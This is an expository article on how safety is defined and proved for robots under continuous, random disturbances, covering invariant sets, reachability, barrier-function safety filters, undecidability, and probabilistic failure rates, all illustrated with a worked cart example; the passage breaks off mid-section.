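# Defining safety for robots in a continuous and random world, and why absolute safety cannot be guaranteed

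## What would it mean for a robot to be absolutely safe?

Robot safety is the study of how to keep moving machines from injuring people or damaging property or themselves. It covers factory arms, warehouse carts, drones, walking robots and self-driving cars. A factory can put a fence around a robot arm, but a car on a public road or a household robot in a kitchen has to work among people whose movements nobody can fully predict. Many of these machines also learn part of their behaviour from data, so their designers have not specified in advance everything the machines will do.

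Absolute safety is the strictest of several definitions of safety that researchers have proposed for robots in a continuous and random world. It requires that no failure ever occur, whatever happens in the environment. Weaker definitions limit the probability of failure, the average harm, or the harm in the worst cases, or keep risk to a level that society accepts. Roboticists often say that absolute safety is impossible to achieve. Testing that claim requires precise definitions of the robot, what acts on it, and what counts as a failure.

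### States, actions and disturbances

A robot's *state* is the set of numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For a drone, these might be its position, speed and tilt, and the positions of nearby trees. Such quantities can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the *state space*, the set of all possible states, is continuous, and no test programme can check every state. The robot influences later states through its *action*, such as a voltage sent to a motor. A *policy* is the rule, designed or learned, that the robot uses to choose its action based on the information it has. A *disturbance* is any influence on the motion that the robot does not choose, such as wind, a slipping wheel or sensor noise. A disturbance is *bounded* if it has a known maximum size.

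One equation ties these together, and two surveys of the field start from it: Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, both write the next state as a function of the present state, the action and the disturbance. About the simplest robot that fits the equation is a cart that must stay close to a wall, perhaps to clean it:

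x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the distance from the wall in centimetres at step t, and the cart takes ten steps a second. The policy sets the move u(t), which is positive when the cart backs away from the wall, and w(t) is the disturbance. The cart fails if x falls below 0, which represents a collision. One possible policy aims for a distance of 3 cm at every step, so u = 3 − x and the next distance is 3 + w.

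The *safe set* is the set of states that count as harmless, here every x from 0 upwards. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the robot passes through in one run. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) defines it by recursion, so the equation yields exactly one trajectory for a given starting state and full sequence of disturbances. If we know the cart's starting point, policy and equation, our only uncertainty about a collision therefore comes from future disturbances.

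The *horizon* is the length of time over which someone claims safety. An hour of the cart's work is 36,000 steps, and a policy with a good safety record over an hour may have a poor one over ten years. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, study linear systems of the cart's type and define safety differently for infinite and finite horizons. Over an infinite horizon, they require the state to stay in the safe set with probability 1, which they note is possible only if the disturbance is bounded. Over a finite horizon, they require only that the whole trajectory stay in the set with a stated probability.

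All of this assumes a safe set, which someone has to define. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that roboticists have traditionally defined safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls or excessive force. That definition has supported decades of mathematics, but it works poorly for a household robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaves a blanket on a space heater. Positions and speeds don't capture why those actions are dangerous, and nobody can list every such case. A proof that a robot never leaves its safe set therefore covers only the hazards its designers considered when defining the set. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a safety claim needs clearly defined hazards and evidence from the relevant operating conditions.

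### Chance and ignorance

The standard model of a robot whose actions have random outcomes is the Markov decision process. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines it by six parts: the states, the actions, a reward for each step, the transition probabilities, the starting-state probabilities, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects these probabilities. If the cart is 10 cm from the wall and moves 2 cm towards it, its next distance scatters around 8 cm just as w scatters around 0. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning built on this model, a robot uses trial and error to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

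A Markov decision process contains randomness, but its transition probabilities are fixed, and the designers of a real robot seldom know them. Statisticians call randomness in the world *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance about the world *epistemic* uncertainty. Either can make the cart hit the wall. For example, a slight slope in the floor might shift the cart 1 mm towards the wall at every step. The slope is not random, but if the designers do not know about it and the policy does not correct for it, the cart drifts 10 cm in ten seconds, or 100 steps. Random slips with a standard deviation (a typical size) of 1 mm, independent and equally likely in either direction, would largely cancel over the same period. Their total would have a standard deviation of only 1 cm, because the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of slips. Designers can measure the slope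 and make the policy allow for it, but they cannot measure a random slip before it happens.

Engineers often put both kinds into w. Schoellig and colleagues analyse robots whose equation is learned from data, and they combine the learned model's error and the outside disturbance into one term. This is sound if the bound on w is large enough to cover both. But treating the slope as another independent random slip would, in this example, underestimate the drift tenfold.

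Other methods treat randomness and ignorance separately. In a *robust* Markov decision process, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also describe, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Wu and colleagues assume that the equation is known but the distribution of the disturbance is not, and they work from a finite sample of disturbances. In their guarantee, ε limits the probability that randomness ever takes the robot out of its safe set, and δ limits the probability that ignorance of the distribution leads to a false certificate because the sample was unlucky.

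People don't fit neatly into either category. A pedestrian may have already decided on their next step without the car knowing, and that step may also depend on what the car does. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating whatever is unaffected by the robot, such as the weather, as random, and whatever reacts to the robot as an opponent, using law and experience to limit the opponent's moves to a reasonable worst case.

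### Absolute and almost-sure safety

A robot is absolutely safe if none of its possible trajectories leads to a failure, whatever disturbances occur and however the people and machines nearby behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) applies the idea to single decisions and calls a car's action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. He et al. use "provable deterministic safety" to mean a proof that a system is safe in all possible scenarios.

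*Almost-sure safety* means that the probability of ever failing is zero under a stated model. It is weaker than absolute safety because an event of probability zero can still be possible. Suppose the disturbance w on the cart can take any value from −1 to 1 cm, all equally likely, and the policy aims for a distance of exactly 1 cm, so that the next distance is 1 + w. Suppose also, for this example, that touching the wall counts as a failure. The cart then fails only if w is exactly −1, which is possible but has probability zero, as does any single value in a continuous range of equally likely values. The probability of failure stays zero however many steps the cart takes, so the cart is almost surely safe but not absolutely safe. Under the original rule, where the cart fails only if x falls below 0, it is also absolutely safe.

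Computer scientists make the same distinction for Markov decision processes and games of chance. In *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, Chatterjee and Piterman (2018) separate "sure" winning, where all paths satisfy a condition, from "almost-sure" winning, where the condition holds with probability 1. Sure winning implies almost-sure winning but not vice versa, and *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) builds on this fact.

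In many robot models, a failure with probability zero is also impossible. This is true if the model has finitely many states, because any failure happens after a finite number of steps and every possible finite sequence of steps has a positive probability. A continuous model needs further conditions for this to hold. Wu and colleagues assume that the next state varies continuously with the present state and the disturbance, that the safe set is bounded and includes its edge, and that the disturbances are independent and have full support. Full support means that the disturbance has a positive probability of landing arbitrarily close to any allowed value.

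If a single allowed sequence of disturbances took the robot out of the safe set, slightly different sequences would too, because the set includes its edge and a robot outside it is therefore some distance away. Together these neighbouring sequences have a positive probability, so the robot would not be almost surely safe. Wu and colleagues prove the stronger result that if the robot has any positive probability of staying in the safe set forever from even one starting state, then the set contains a region that the robot, once inside, never leaves under any allowed disturbance.

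Brunke and colleagues treat a constraint that holds with probability 1 as identical to a hard constraint, which is harmless under these conditions. The difference between the model and the world matters more. If the engineers assume a disturbance of at most 1 cm and a passing forklift nudges the cart by 20 cm, the cart hits the wall even though its probability of failure in the model is still zero. Absolute safety, taken literally, would have to cover the forklift. In practice, every proof of absolute safety covers only the events the designers allow for, and Brunke and colleagues state explicitly that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions in the formal problem.

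### The claim that absolute safety is unachievable

*Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (Pecka and Svoboda, 2014) reviews ways for a robot to try unfamiliar states without getting into danger. Its abstract mentions the problem of defining safety in real applications and adds in parentheses that "apparently absolute safety is unachievable in the continuous and random real world".

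This remark is an observation, not a theorem. It is qualified by "apparently" and does not specify the safe set, the horizon or the disturbances, as a theorem would. Continuity and randomness alone do not rule out absolute safety. The cart's state is continuous and its disturbance is random, yet if the disturbance never exceeds 1 cm, a cart that starts at 3 cm and aims for 3 cm at every step stays between 2 and 4 cm forever. The remark must therefore depend on something else about the "real world". Perhaps real disturbances have no dependable maximum, or people nearby can do things that no policy can counter, or a robot that is still learning cannot yet tell which actions are dangerous. Each of these arguments has its own assumptions, and one could hold for a given robot while the others fail.

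Later papers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Shalev-Shwartz et al. point out that a car surrounded by other vehicles can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. This argument holds even without randomness, as long as other drivers are free to act badly. He et al. call deterministic safety ideal in theory but impractical for complex robots, because the computations become enormous and the resulting guarantees too cautious. They add that, as far as they know, nobody can yet prove that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic. Their argument is about the difficulty of proving safety, and it leaves open whether a perfectly safe policy exists.

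Researchers who give up on absolute safety have not agreed on a replacement. Many later papers reuse García and Fernández's (2015) definition of safe reinforcement learning, which requires "reasonable" performance, respect for safety constraints, or both. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, a correct objective, and openness to human intervention. A definition can also be too strict to be useful. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (2016), Pecka, Svoboda, and their colleagues reject the requirement that a robot always be able to return to its starting state, because it would rule out every task with a step the robot cannot undo.

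The main candidate definitions of safety place different requirements on the cart. If safety means never leaving the safe set, the cart is safe only if its policy keeps x at 0 or above under every allowed disturbance. Engineers often prove this with a barrier function, which limits how fast the cart may approach the wall. A chance constraint allows the cart to hit the wall, provided that the probability of a collision within a set period, such as an hour, stays below a stated level. An expected-cost constraint assigns each collision a numerical loss and keeps the average total below a limit, so a rare hard crash can count the same as many light bumps. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two cases because it averages the loss over only the worst share of runs, such as the worst 1%. Tolerable risk also depends on facts outside the equation. A regulator might accept a foam-covered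 cart that bumps a warehouse wall every week but forbid a steel cart that hits a wall beside a hospital bed once a year.

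## Can a robot be proved never to leave a safe set?

Control engineers can prove that some robots, including some that learn, will stay in their safe sets forever under every disturbance the engineers allow for. Most of the methods use an *invariant set*, a set of states that the robot can always stay in once it is there.

### Invariant sets

A robot that has not yet hit anything may already be unable to avoid a collision. Suppose the cart from the previous section is heavy and needs time to brake. If it rolls towards the wall at 100 cm/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 200 cm/s each second, it needs 25 cm to stop. If it is still moving at 100 cm/s when it is 20 cm from the wall, no action can prevent the collision. Schoellig and colleagues define safety through invariance because meeting the constraints now does not guarantee that the robot can meet them later. The states in which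 the heavy cart still has its full braking distance, v²/400 cm at a speed of v cm/s, form an invariant set, but the larger set of all states in which it is not touching the wall is not invariant.

A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there. A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, the robot has at least one permitted action that keeps it in the set. With disturbances, that action must keep the robot in the set under every allowed disturbance.

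Invariance lets us prove that a robot never leaves a set by proving something about a single step from any point in it. If the robot starts in the set, and every step that begins in the set also ends in it, then by induction the robot stays there forever. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) bases its whole survey of learning robots with hard guarantees on this argument.

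The original cart has no momentum and follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). From here on, let the disturbance w be anything from −5 to 5 cm, so its bound W is 5 cm. When the cart is at the wall, at x = 0, the disturbance may push it 5 cm the wrong way, and the motor has to be able to move it 5 cm back in the same step. If the motor can do that, the safe set x ≥ 0 is invariant. If the motor can move the cart only 3 cm per step, the set is not invariant, and the next question is whether some smaller set is.

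### A game against the worst disturbance

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* answers that question by treating safety as a game between two players. One player chooses the robot's actions and tries to keep it out of unsafe states, and the other chooses the disturbances and tries to drive it into them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The first aircraft is the robot, and the second is treated as the disturbance. The method finds every state from which the second aircraft could bring the two closer than five miles whatever the first one does, and all states outside that region are safe.

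The disturbance has a small advantage in this game. At each moment it can depend on the action the robot has just chosen, but not on later actions. Bansal and colleagues stress that real wind does not react to a drone's motors. The game includes this rule because the worst disturbance for the chosen action could still occur by chance, and a guarantee must hold even then.

For the cart, the calculation fits on one line. Let V_k(x) be the smallest distance from the wall that the cart reaches over the next k steps if both players do their best. With no steps left, V_0(x) = x. With one more step to go,

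V_{k+1}(x) = min{ x, max over u of min over w of V_k(x + u + w) }.

*GUARDIAN* (2026), a study of safety filters for robots whose vision an attacker may disturb, uses the same step-by-step form of the game. If the motor can move the cart 3 cm per step and the disturbance can move it 5 cm, the cart gets 2 cm closer to the wall each step in the worst case, so V_k(x) = x − 2k. A cart that starts at 20 cm is safe for ten steps, or one second, and may hit the wall on the eleventh. No starting distance is safe forever, so the safe set contains no smaller invariant set. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) states the general rule that if the set of winning states is empty, nobody can guarantee safety against the worst disturbance. If the motor can move the cart 5 cm or more per step, then V_k(x) = x for every k, and the whole safe set is invariant.

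In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which computers usually solve on a grid of states. The solution gives the largest set from which the robot can stay safe, together with the action to take at the set's edge. No other method gives as complete an answer for general nonlinear robots, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

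A *barrier function* avoids solving the game. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind. In the version for robots that move in steps, which Schoellig and colleagues give, the policy must satisfy

h(next state) − h(present state) ≥ −γ h(present state),

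where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. (They allow a more general function in place of the factor γ.) Put differently, a single step may use up at most the fraction γ of the remaining margin. If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative after the step, so the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant.

The natural choice for the cart is h(x) = x. The next distance is x + u + w, and the worst disturbance is −W, so the condition becomes x + u − W ≥ (1 − γ)x, or

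u ≥ W − γx.

Suppose the cart is at x = 20 cm and γ = 0.5. Then u must be at least 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the cart may move at most 5 cm towards the wall. If the disturbance then pushes it another 5 cm the same way, it ends up at 10 cm, half its original distance from the wall.

A *safety filter* applies this condition to a policy that nobody has proved safe. If the policy proposes an action that violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that meets it. Suppose the cart has learned to aim for 3 cm from the wall, which was safe when disturbances never exceeded 1 cm but is not safe now. At 20 cm it proposes u = −17. The filter changes this to −5, and the cart lands somewhere between 10 and 20 cm. The proof uses only the filter's inequality, so the policy can be a neural network that no one understands. For robots whose motion depends linearly on the action, finding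 the closest permitted action in continuous time is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a compact statement of this filter and the invariance it provides.

The number γ sets how cautious the filter is. With γ = 0.1, the filter would make a cart 20 cm from the wall back away by 3 cm. With γ = 1, it would let the cart aim for any distance down to 5 cm. With γ = 0.5, a cart whose policy keeps pushing towards the wall settles around 10 cm away when there is no disturbance. The cart is then safe, but it cannot clean the wall if it needs to be within 3 cm to do so.

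Tuning γ cannot make up for a weak motor. At x = 0 the condition is u ≥ W for every γ, so at the edge of its safe set the cart can be kept safe only if the motor can move it by W in one step. If a filter ignores the motor's limits, the robot may reach a state where no available action satisfies the inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for linear systems that show in advance where safety and motor limits conflict, and which of these conflicts no tuning can remove.

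Leaving the disturbance out of the condition weakens the guarantee by an amount that engineers can calculate. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a larger version of the original set can still stay invariant. For the cart, a filter designed with W = 0 permits any u ≥ −γx. If γ = 0.5 and there are disturbances of 5 cm, the invariant set is x ≥ −10, so the cart could end up as far as 10 cm inside the wall. A small overshoot may be harmless for a drone with room to spare, and engineers can allow for it by moving the edge of the safe set inwards.

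Schoellig and colleagues compare both approaches with a *predictive safety filter*. At every step, the filter plans a short backup trajectory that starts with an action close to the proposed one, respects all constraints, and ends in a small set already proved invariant. A drone's backup might end in a steady hover. If a later step finds no new plan, the robot can follow the last one. This method doesn't require solving the game or finding a barrier function for the whole safe set. Engineers only have to prove the small set invariant in advance, but the robot has to solve a planning problem many times a second. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does nearly all of its computation beforehand. A barrier function takes little computation to use, but finding one for a nonlinear robot is difficult, and the set it certifies is usually smaller than the largest possible safe set.

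### What a continuous state space changes

The proof above covers all of the cart's infinitely many safe states at once, without checking each one. For any x ≥ 0, the filter ensures that the next distance is at least (1 − γ)x, which is not negative.

Checking states one by one cannot prove that a robot will never leave a safe set. A simple model of a drone has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation speed. Dividing the range of each variable into 100 cells produces 100¹² = 10²⁴ cells. A computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about 32 million years, and if it checked one point in each cell, all the other points would remain unchecked. The number of cells grows in the same way for Hamilton–Jacobi solvers that use grids, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit of these solvers at about four state variables. Bansal and colleagues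 describe a way to avoid this growth for robots whose equations split into smaller, loosely coupled parts, which made exact computations possible for a drone model with ten variables.

Engineers can extend a check from one point to its neighbours if they know how fast the checked quantity can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by d never changes its output by more than L × d. Suppose the cart runs a learned policy without a filter, and m(x), its distance from the wall after the worst disturbance in the next step, has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The engineers compute m every 0.2 cm from 0 to 100 cm, which takes 501 checks. Every state in this range is within 0.1 cm of a checked one, so m can be at most 0.3 cm lower there than at the nearest check. If m is at least 0.3 cm at every check, the cart can't hit the wall in one step from any state in this range. Larger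 distances need no check if the cart can't move more than 90 cm in a step.

The same reasoning covers the time between steps. A cart that has a top speed of 40 cm/s and is checked every tenth of a second is always within 0.05 seconds of a check, so it can be at most 2 cm closer to the wall than the nearest check showed. Lipschitz bounds make a finite number of checks sufficient, but in 12 dimensions the grid is still unmanageably large. The bounds also fail for abrupt motion. In the usual models of a walking robot, the speed of a foot jumps when it hits the floor, so no finite L can bound the change.

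Another approach computes with sets of states. A program starts with all the states the robot might be in now. For each later step, it computes a set containing every state the robot could then be in. These sets may include states the robot can't reach, but they must include every state it can. If they stay inside the safe set, the robot's real trajectory does too. Krasowski and colleagues note that the check may therefore reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

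A crude enclosure can reject nearly every policy, including safe ones. Suppose the cart aims for 7 cm, so that u = 7 − x and the true next distance is between 2 and 12 cm. A program starts with x between 2 and 12, computes that u is between −5 and 5, and then adds the two ranges as if they were unrelated. It gets a range from −3 to 17 for x + u, which is always exactly 7. After adding the disturbance, it gets a range from −8 to 22 cm and rejects a safe policy. Better programs track how quantities depend on each other, and for most set shapes their running time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. They still lose some precision at every step, so a robot that relies on them may keep a larger distance than it needs to.

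Researchers increasingly represent the value function or the barrier function with a neural network, which needs no grid. The network is only an approximation, so they must then prove that it has the required property everywhere. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) surveys the tools for this, such as Lipschitz bounds and solvers that search exhaustively for a counterexample. It notes that most methods rely heavily on such solvers, whose running time grows exponentially for deep networks. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound ε on the network's error over the whole region of interest. Engineers can use that bound to build one set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and another guaranteed to lie within it.

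### What undecidability shows

A result in computer science seems to set a harder limit. A *hybrid automaton* is a model that combines continuous variables with discrete modes, like a robot that switches between driving and docking. Its *reachability problem* asks whether the system can ever reach a given set of states. Proving that a robot never leaves its safe set means showing that the unsafe states are unreachable. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (1995) that this problem is undecidable even for some very simple kinds of hybrid automata, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every automaton of that kind.

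One of their examples is a timed automaton with a single stopwatch added. A timed automaton's only continuous variables are clocks, which it can reset and compare with fixed numbers. The stopwatch is a clock that it can also pause. The proofs start from an older result about two-counter machines, toy computers that can only add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test for zero. These machines can still run any program, and no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it will ever halt. In the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, Mitra explains that a hybrid automaton can imitate a two-counter machine and reach a chosen state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that solved reachability for all these automata would therefore also solve the halting problem.

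Undecidability is a property of a class of systems, so it does not show that a particular robot is unsafe or that no proof of its safety exists. The cart may belong to an undecidable class, but its proof still takes two lines. In practice, engineers use programs that answer either "safe" or "don't know", which the theorem permits. They can also choose a simpler model. Henzinger and colleagues (1998) give an algorithm for automata whose variables change independently, at speeds within constant ranges, and are given a new value whenever their range changes. The memory the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

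Some undecidability results also depend on real numbers having infinite precision. An automaton can store the count n as a clock reading of 1/2ⁿ seconds. By n = 40, that is less than a trillionth of a second, far finer than a robot's sensors can resolve. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) gives an example in which reachability is decidable if the numbers the clocks are compared with have rational coefficients. It becomes undecidable if the coefficients may be 1 and √2, although no measurement of a robot could distinguish the two cases.

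*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that limiting the time makes the problem decidable for rectangular automata, whose variables change at speeds within fixed ranges, if no variable decreases. If variables can both rise and fall, as a cart's position does, the problem remains undecidable for the class as a whole.

### Sensors near the edge

The proofs so far assume that the robot knows its state. Suppose the cart's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 cm in either direction. If it reads 0.5 cm, the true distance could be 1.5 cm, or the cart could already have failed, and no computation can tell which from that reading. Farther from the edge, the error only makes the filter more cautious. When the sensor reads 20 cm, the filter can assume the smallest possible distance, 19 cm, and require u ≥ 5 − 0.5 × 19 = −4.5 instead of −5. The guarantee holds as long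 as the sensor's error has a reliable bound. Krasowski and colleagues therefore insist that engineers also verify the perception system, which for a robot with cameras may be harder than verifying its motion.

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, study robots that estimate their state from noisy measurements. They argue that applying an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi filter to the estimate is unsound, because by the time the filter intervenes, the robot's true state may already make failure unavoidable. Adding a fixed margin is not a good remedy, because the error changes as the robot moves. A margin that is big enough now may be too small later, and one that is always big enough excludes safe states unnecessarily whenever the estimate is good. Their method includes the uncertainty in the state. It assumes the worst case for both the physical disturbance and unexpected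 measurements, up to a bound, and enlarges the unsafe set when the robot's position is less certain.

In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the ordinary filter treated the estimate as exact. However, the guarantee is weaker than invariance because Paudel and Borquez model noise that has no maximum size. Their method ensures only that the robot is safe with a stated probability at each instant, and they do not establish that probability for the whole trajectory. A risk of 1% at each instant can add up to much more than 1% over an hour.

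### Robots that learn under hard guarantees

*Provably safe reinforcement learning* uses these proofs to keep a learning robot in the safe set from the first trial. It checks each proposed action as it comes up, which requires a proof only for the present state. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, considers it infeasible for many tasks to train the policy first and then verify it for every possible state. For a self-driving car, engineers would have to list every possible traffic situation and repeat the proof each time the policy changed.

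Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they handle unsafe actions. *Action replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, such as a random one or one chosen by a fixed backup controller. *Action projection* picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as the cart's filter does. *Action masking* prevents the policy from proposing unsafe actions. They tested the methods in simulation on a pendulum that had to balance upright and a drone that had to hover while moving only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated every run with ten random seeds. For both tasks they first computed an invariant set that accounted for bounded disturbances.

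None of the provably safe methods left the safe set during training. The same algorithms without protection did, and kept doing so after their performance had levelled off. Of the provably safe methods, action replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. When the researchers also deducted reward for every unsafe action an algorithm proposed, action replacement and action projection both outperformed the average of the unprotected algorithms.

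The perfect safety record confirmed that the theorem was correctly implemented, but the experiment did not test the theorem's assumptions, because the drone's disturbances came from the same bounded set that the proof assumed. Both tasks were also small, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the drone. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 papers and found few studies of high-dimensional nonlinear systems and few real-world applications. When they used projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so a robot that uses projection needs a backup.

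Bansal and colleagues describe some evidence from hardware. A small drone learned to fly by reinforcement learning under a Hamilton–Jacobi filter without crashing, although the filter modeled the drone only crudely, as a single moving point. The filter also took over when new observations suggested its model might be wrong, and the drone moved safely away from a strong disturbance the experimenters introduced. The filter's guarantee was partly probabilistic.

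*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) extends hard guarantees to more agile robots. The method starts from a small invariant set around an equilibrium, in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot. It then trains a backup policy to bring the robot into that set quickly from as many states as possible. During operation, the robot simulates the backup from its current state and permits only actions after which the backup would still succeed. The learned backup needs no proof, because the simulation checks what it would do. A poor backup shrinks the permitted region but does not make it unsafe.

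Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 m while staying under a ceiling of 3 m, so it could not follow the loop exactly without breaking the safety rule. In 10,000 flights, 1,000 for each of ten training runs, it never crossed the ceiling. A policy trained with a heavy penalty for crossing stayed below the ceiling in 99.9% of flights, and a common method that limits average violations did so in 70%. An earlier method based on barrier functions was also safe every time, but it typically strayed 3.7 m from the loop, compared with 0.6 m for the new method. When they removed the protective layer from their trained system, no flight was safe. The policy had learned to rely on the layer, so it has to be deployed with it.

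Their theorem assumes that the drone's equations are known exactly and contain no disturbance, a stronger assumption than that of Krasowski and colleagues, who allow bounded disturbances. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also simulates a backup, for a simulated car confined by walls. The check proves safety there because the car can stop, and a stopped car is safe. The same paper also tested a filter based on a neural network's estimate of safety, which made violations much rarer but did not guarantee safety.

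For larger systems, learned methods have so far advanced faster than proofs. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learned accurate value functions for problems with up to 80 state variables and applied their method to a small racing car with more than 16,000 sensor inputs. But accuracy doesn't prove safety, because one wrongly classified state may be enough for a crash. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, warn that learned approximations may mark unsafe states as safe, and offer a probabilistic certificate instead of a strict one.

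Other researchers are trying to close the gap by improving verification. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), Clement, Pierro and colleagues search for states that a network misclassifies and retrain it on them. This gave larger certified regions and faster certification on all of their test problems. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) presents a filter that learns without a model of the robot. A program can verify the filter's invariance, but the paper leaves high-dimensional continuous tasks to future work.

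### The conditions in every guarantee

Under all the strict guarantees above, the robot never leaves the safe set provided that it starts in the invariant set, its model covers everything its body can do, and every disturbance and sensor error stays within its bound. The model need not be exact. Krasowski and colleagues require only that it be *conformant*, meaning that it allows for at least everything the real system does. Showing that a real robot meets these conditions takes evidence beyond the proof. Engineers can compare the model with recordings of the robot, but recordings cover only what has happened so far.

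When a condition fails, the theorem no longer applies, and whether the cart stays safe depends on chance and its distance from the wall. A cart at the wall will hit it if a 6 cm shove comes while the motor is moving the cart 5 cm away. If the same shove comes when the cart is 20 cm from the wall and the filter is letting it approach by 5 cm, the cart ends up 9 cm from the wall. The engineers could raise W to 20 cm to cover the passing forklift from the previous section. The motor would then need to be able to move the cart 20 cm in a tenth of a second, and with γ = 0.5 the filter would hold the cart about 40 cm from the wall it is supposed to clean.

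## Why does random disturbance leave some risk?

Every strict guarantee in the previous section assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size, but many models of noise set no maximum. In the most common one, the Gaussian distribution or bell curve, large disturbances are rare but any size is possible, so a cart at any distance from the wall has some chance of hitting it in the next step.

Researchers often make the stronger claim that a robot exposed to such noise is certain to fail eventually. This is true only under an extra condition, and even then the failure could take minutes or longer than the age of the universe. For people who work near the robot, how long it takes to fail matters more than the certainty that it will.

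### When failure is certain

Suppose that from every safe state the robot has a probability of at least ε of failing within the next N steps. It then survives the first N steps with a probability of at most 1 − ε. If it survives them, it is still in some safe state, so the same limit applies to the next N steps. Its probability of surviving kN steps is therefore at most

(1 − ε)^k,

which approaches zero as k grows. The robot eventually fails with probability 1, after at most N/ε steps on average. The argument works for any ε above zero, however small, provided that the same ε and N hold for every safe state.

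Suppose the disturbance w on the cart is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The policy aims for 10 cm from the wall at every step, so the next distance is always 10 + w cm. The cart hits the wall if w is below −10 cm, which is five standard deviations below the mean. The probability of this is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per step. At ten steps a second, the cart runs for about 97 hours on average before it hits the wall, and the risk of a collision in any one hour is about 1%.

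A few centimetres make a large difference:

| Distance the cart aims for | Chance of a collision per step | Mean time to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 74 seconds |
| 8 cm | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 53 minutes |
| 10 cm | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 97 hours |
| 12 cm | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 years |
| 14 cm | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2,500 years |

Someone who buys a single cart might accept a collision every 3.2 years, but a warehouse that runs 1,000 of them would have a collision about every 28 hours.

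The figures are just as sensitive to the noise. If its standard deviation is 2.5 cm instead of 2 cm, the cart that aims for 10 cm lasts 53 minutes instead of 97 hours. The shape of the distribution can matter even more. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian one, the same cart lasts about four minutes. How long the cart lasts depends almost entirely on the rarest disturbances, about which engineers have the least data.

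If the cart has walls on both sides, no policy can prevent it from eventually failing. In an aisle that leaves it 20 cm to move in, the safest aim is the middle, 10 cm from each wall, where its chance of a collision is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. The chance is at least this high in every state and under every policy, including any that the cart might learn, so the survival argument applies with N = 1.

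### Robots that can keep retreating

A robot can escape the argument if it can keep moving to safer and safer states. Suppose the cart has only one wall to avoid and backs away from it by a steady μ cm per step, while noise with standard deviation σ pushes it to and fro. If it starts x cm from the wall, its probability of ever hitting the wall is

exp(−2μx/σ²).

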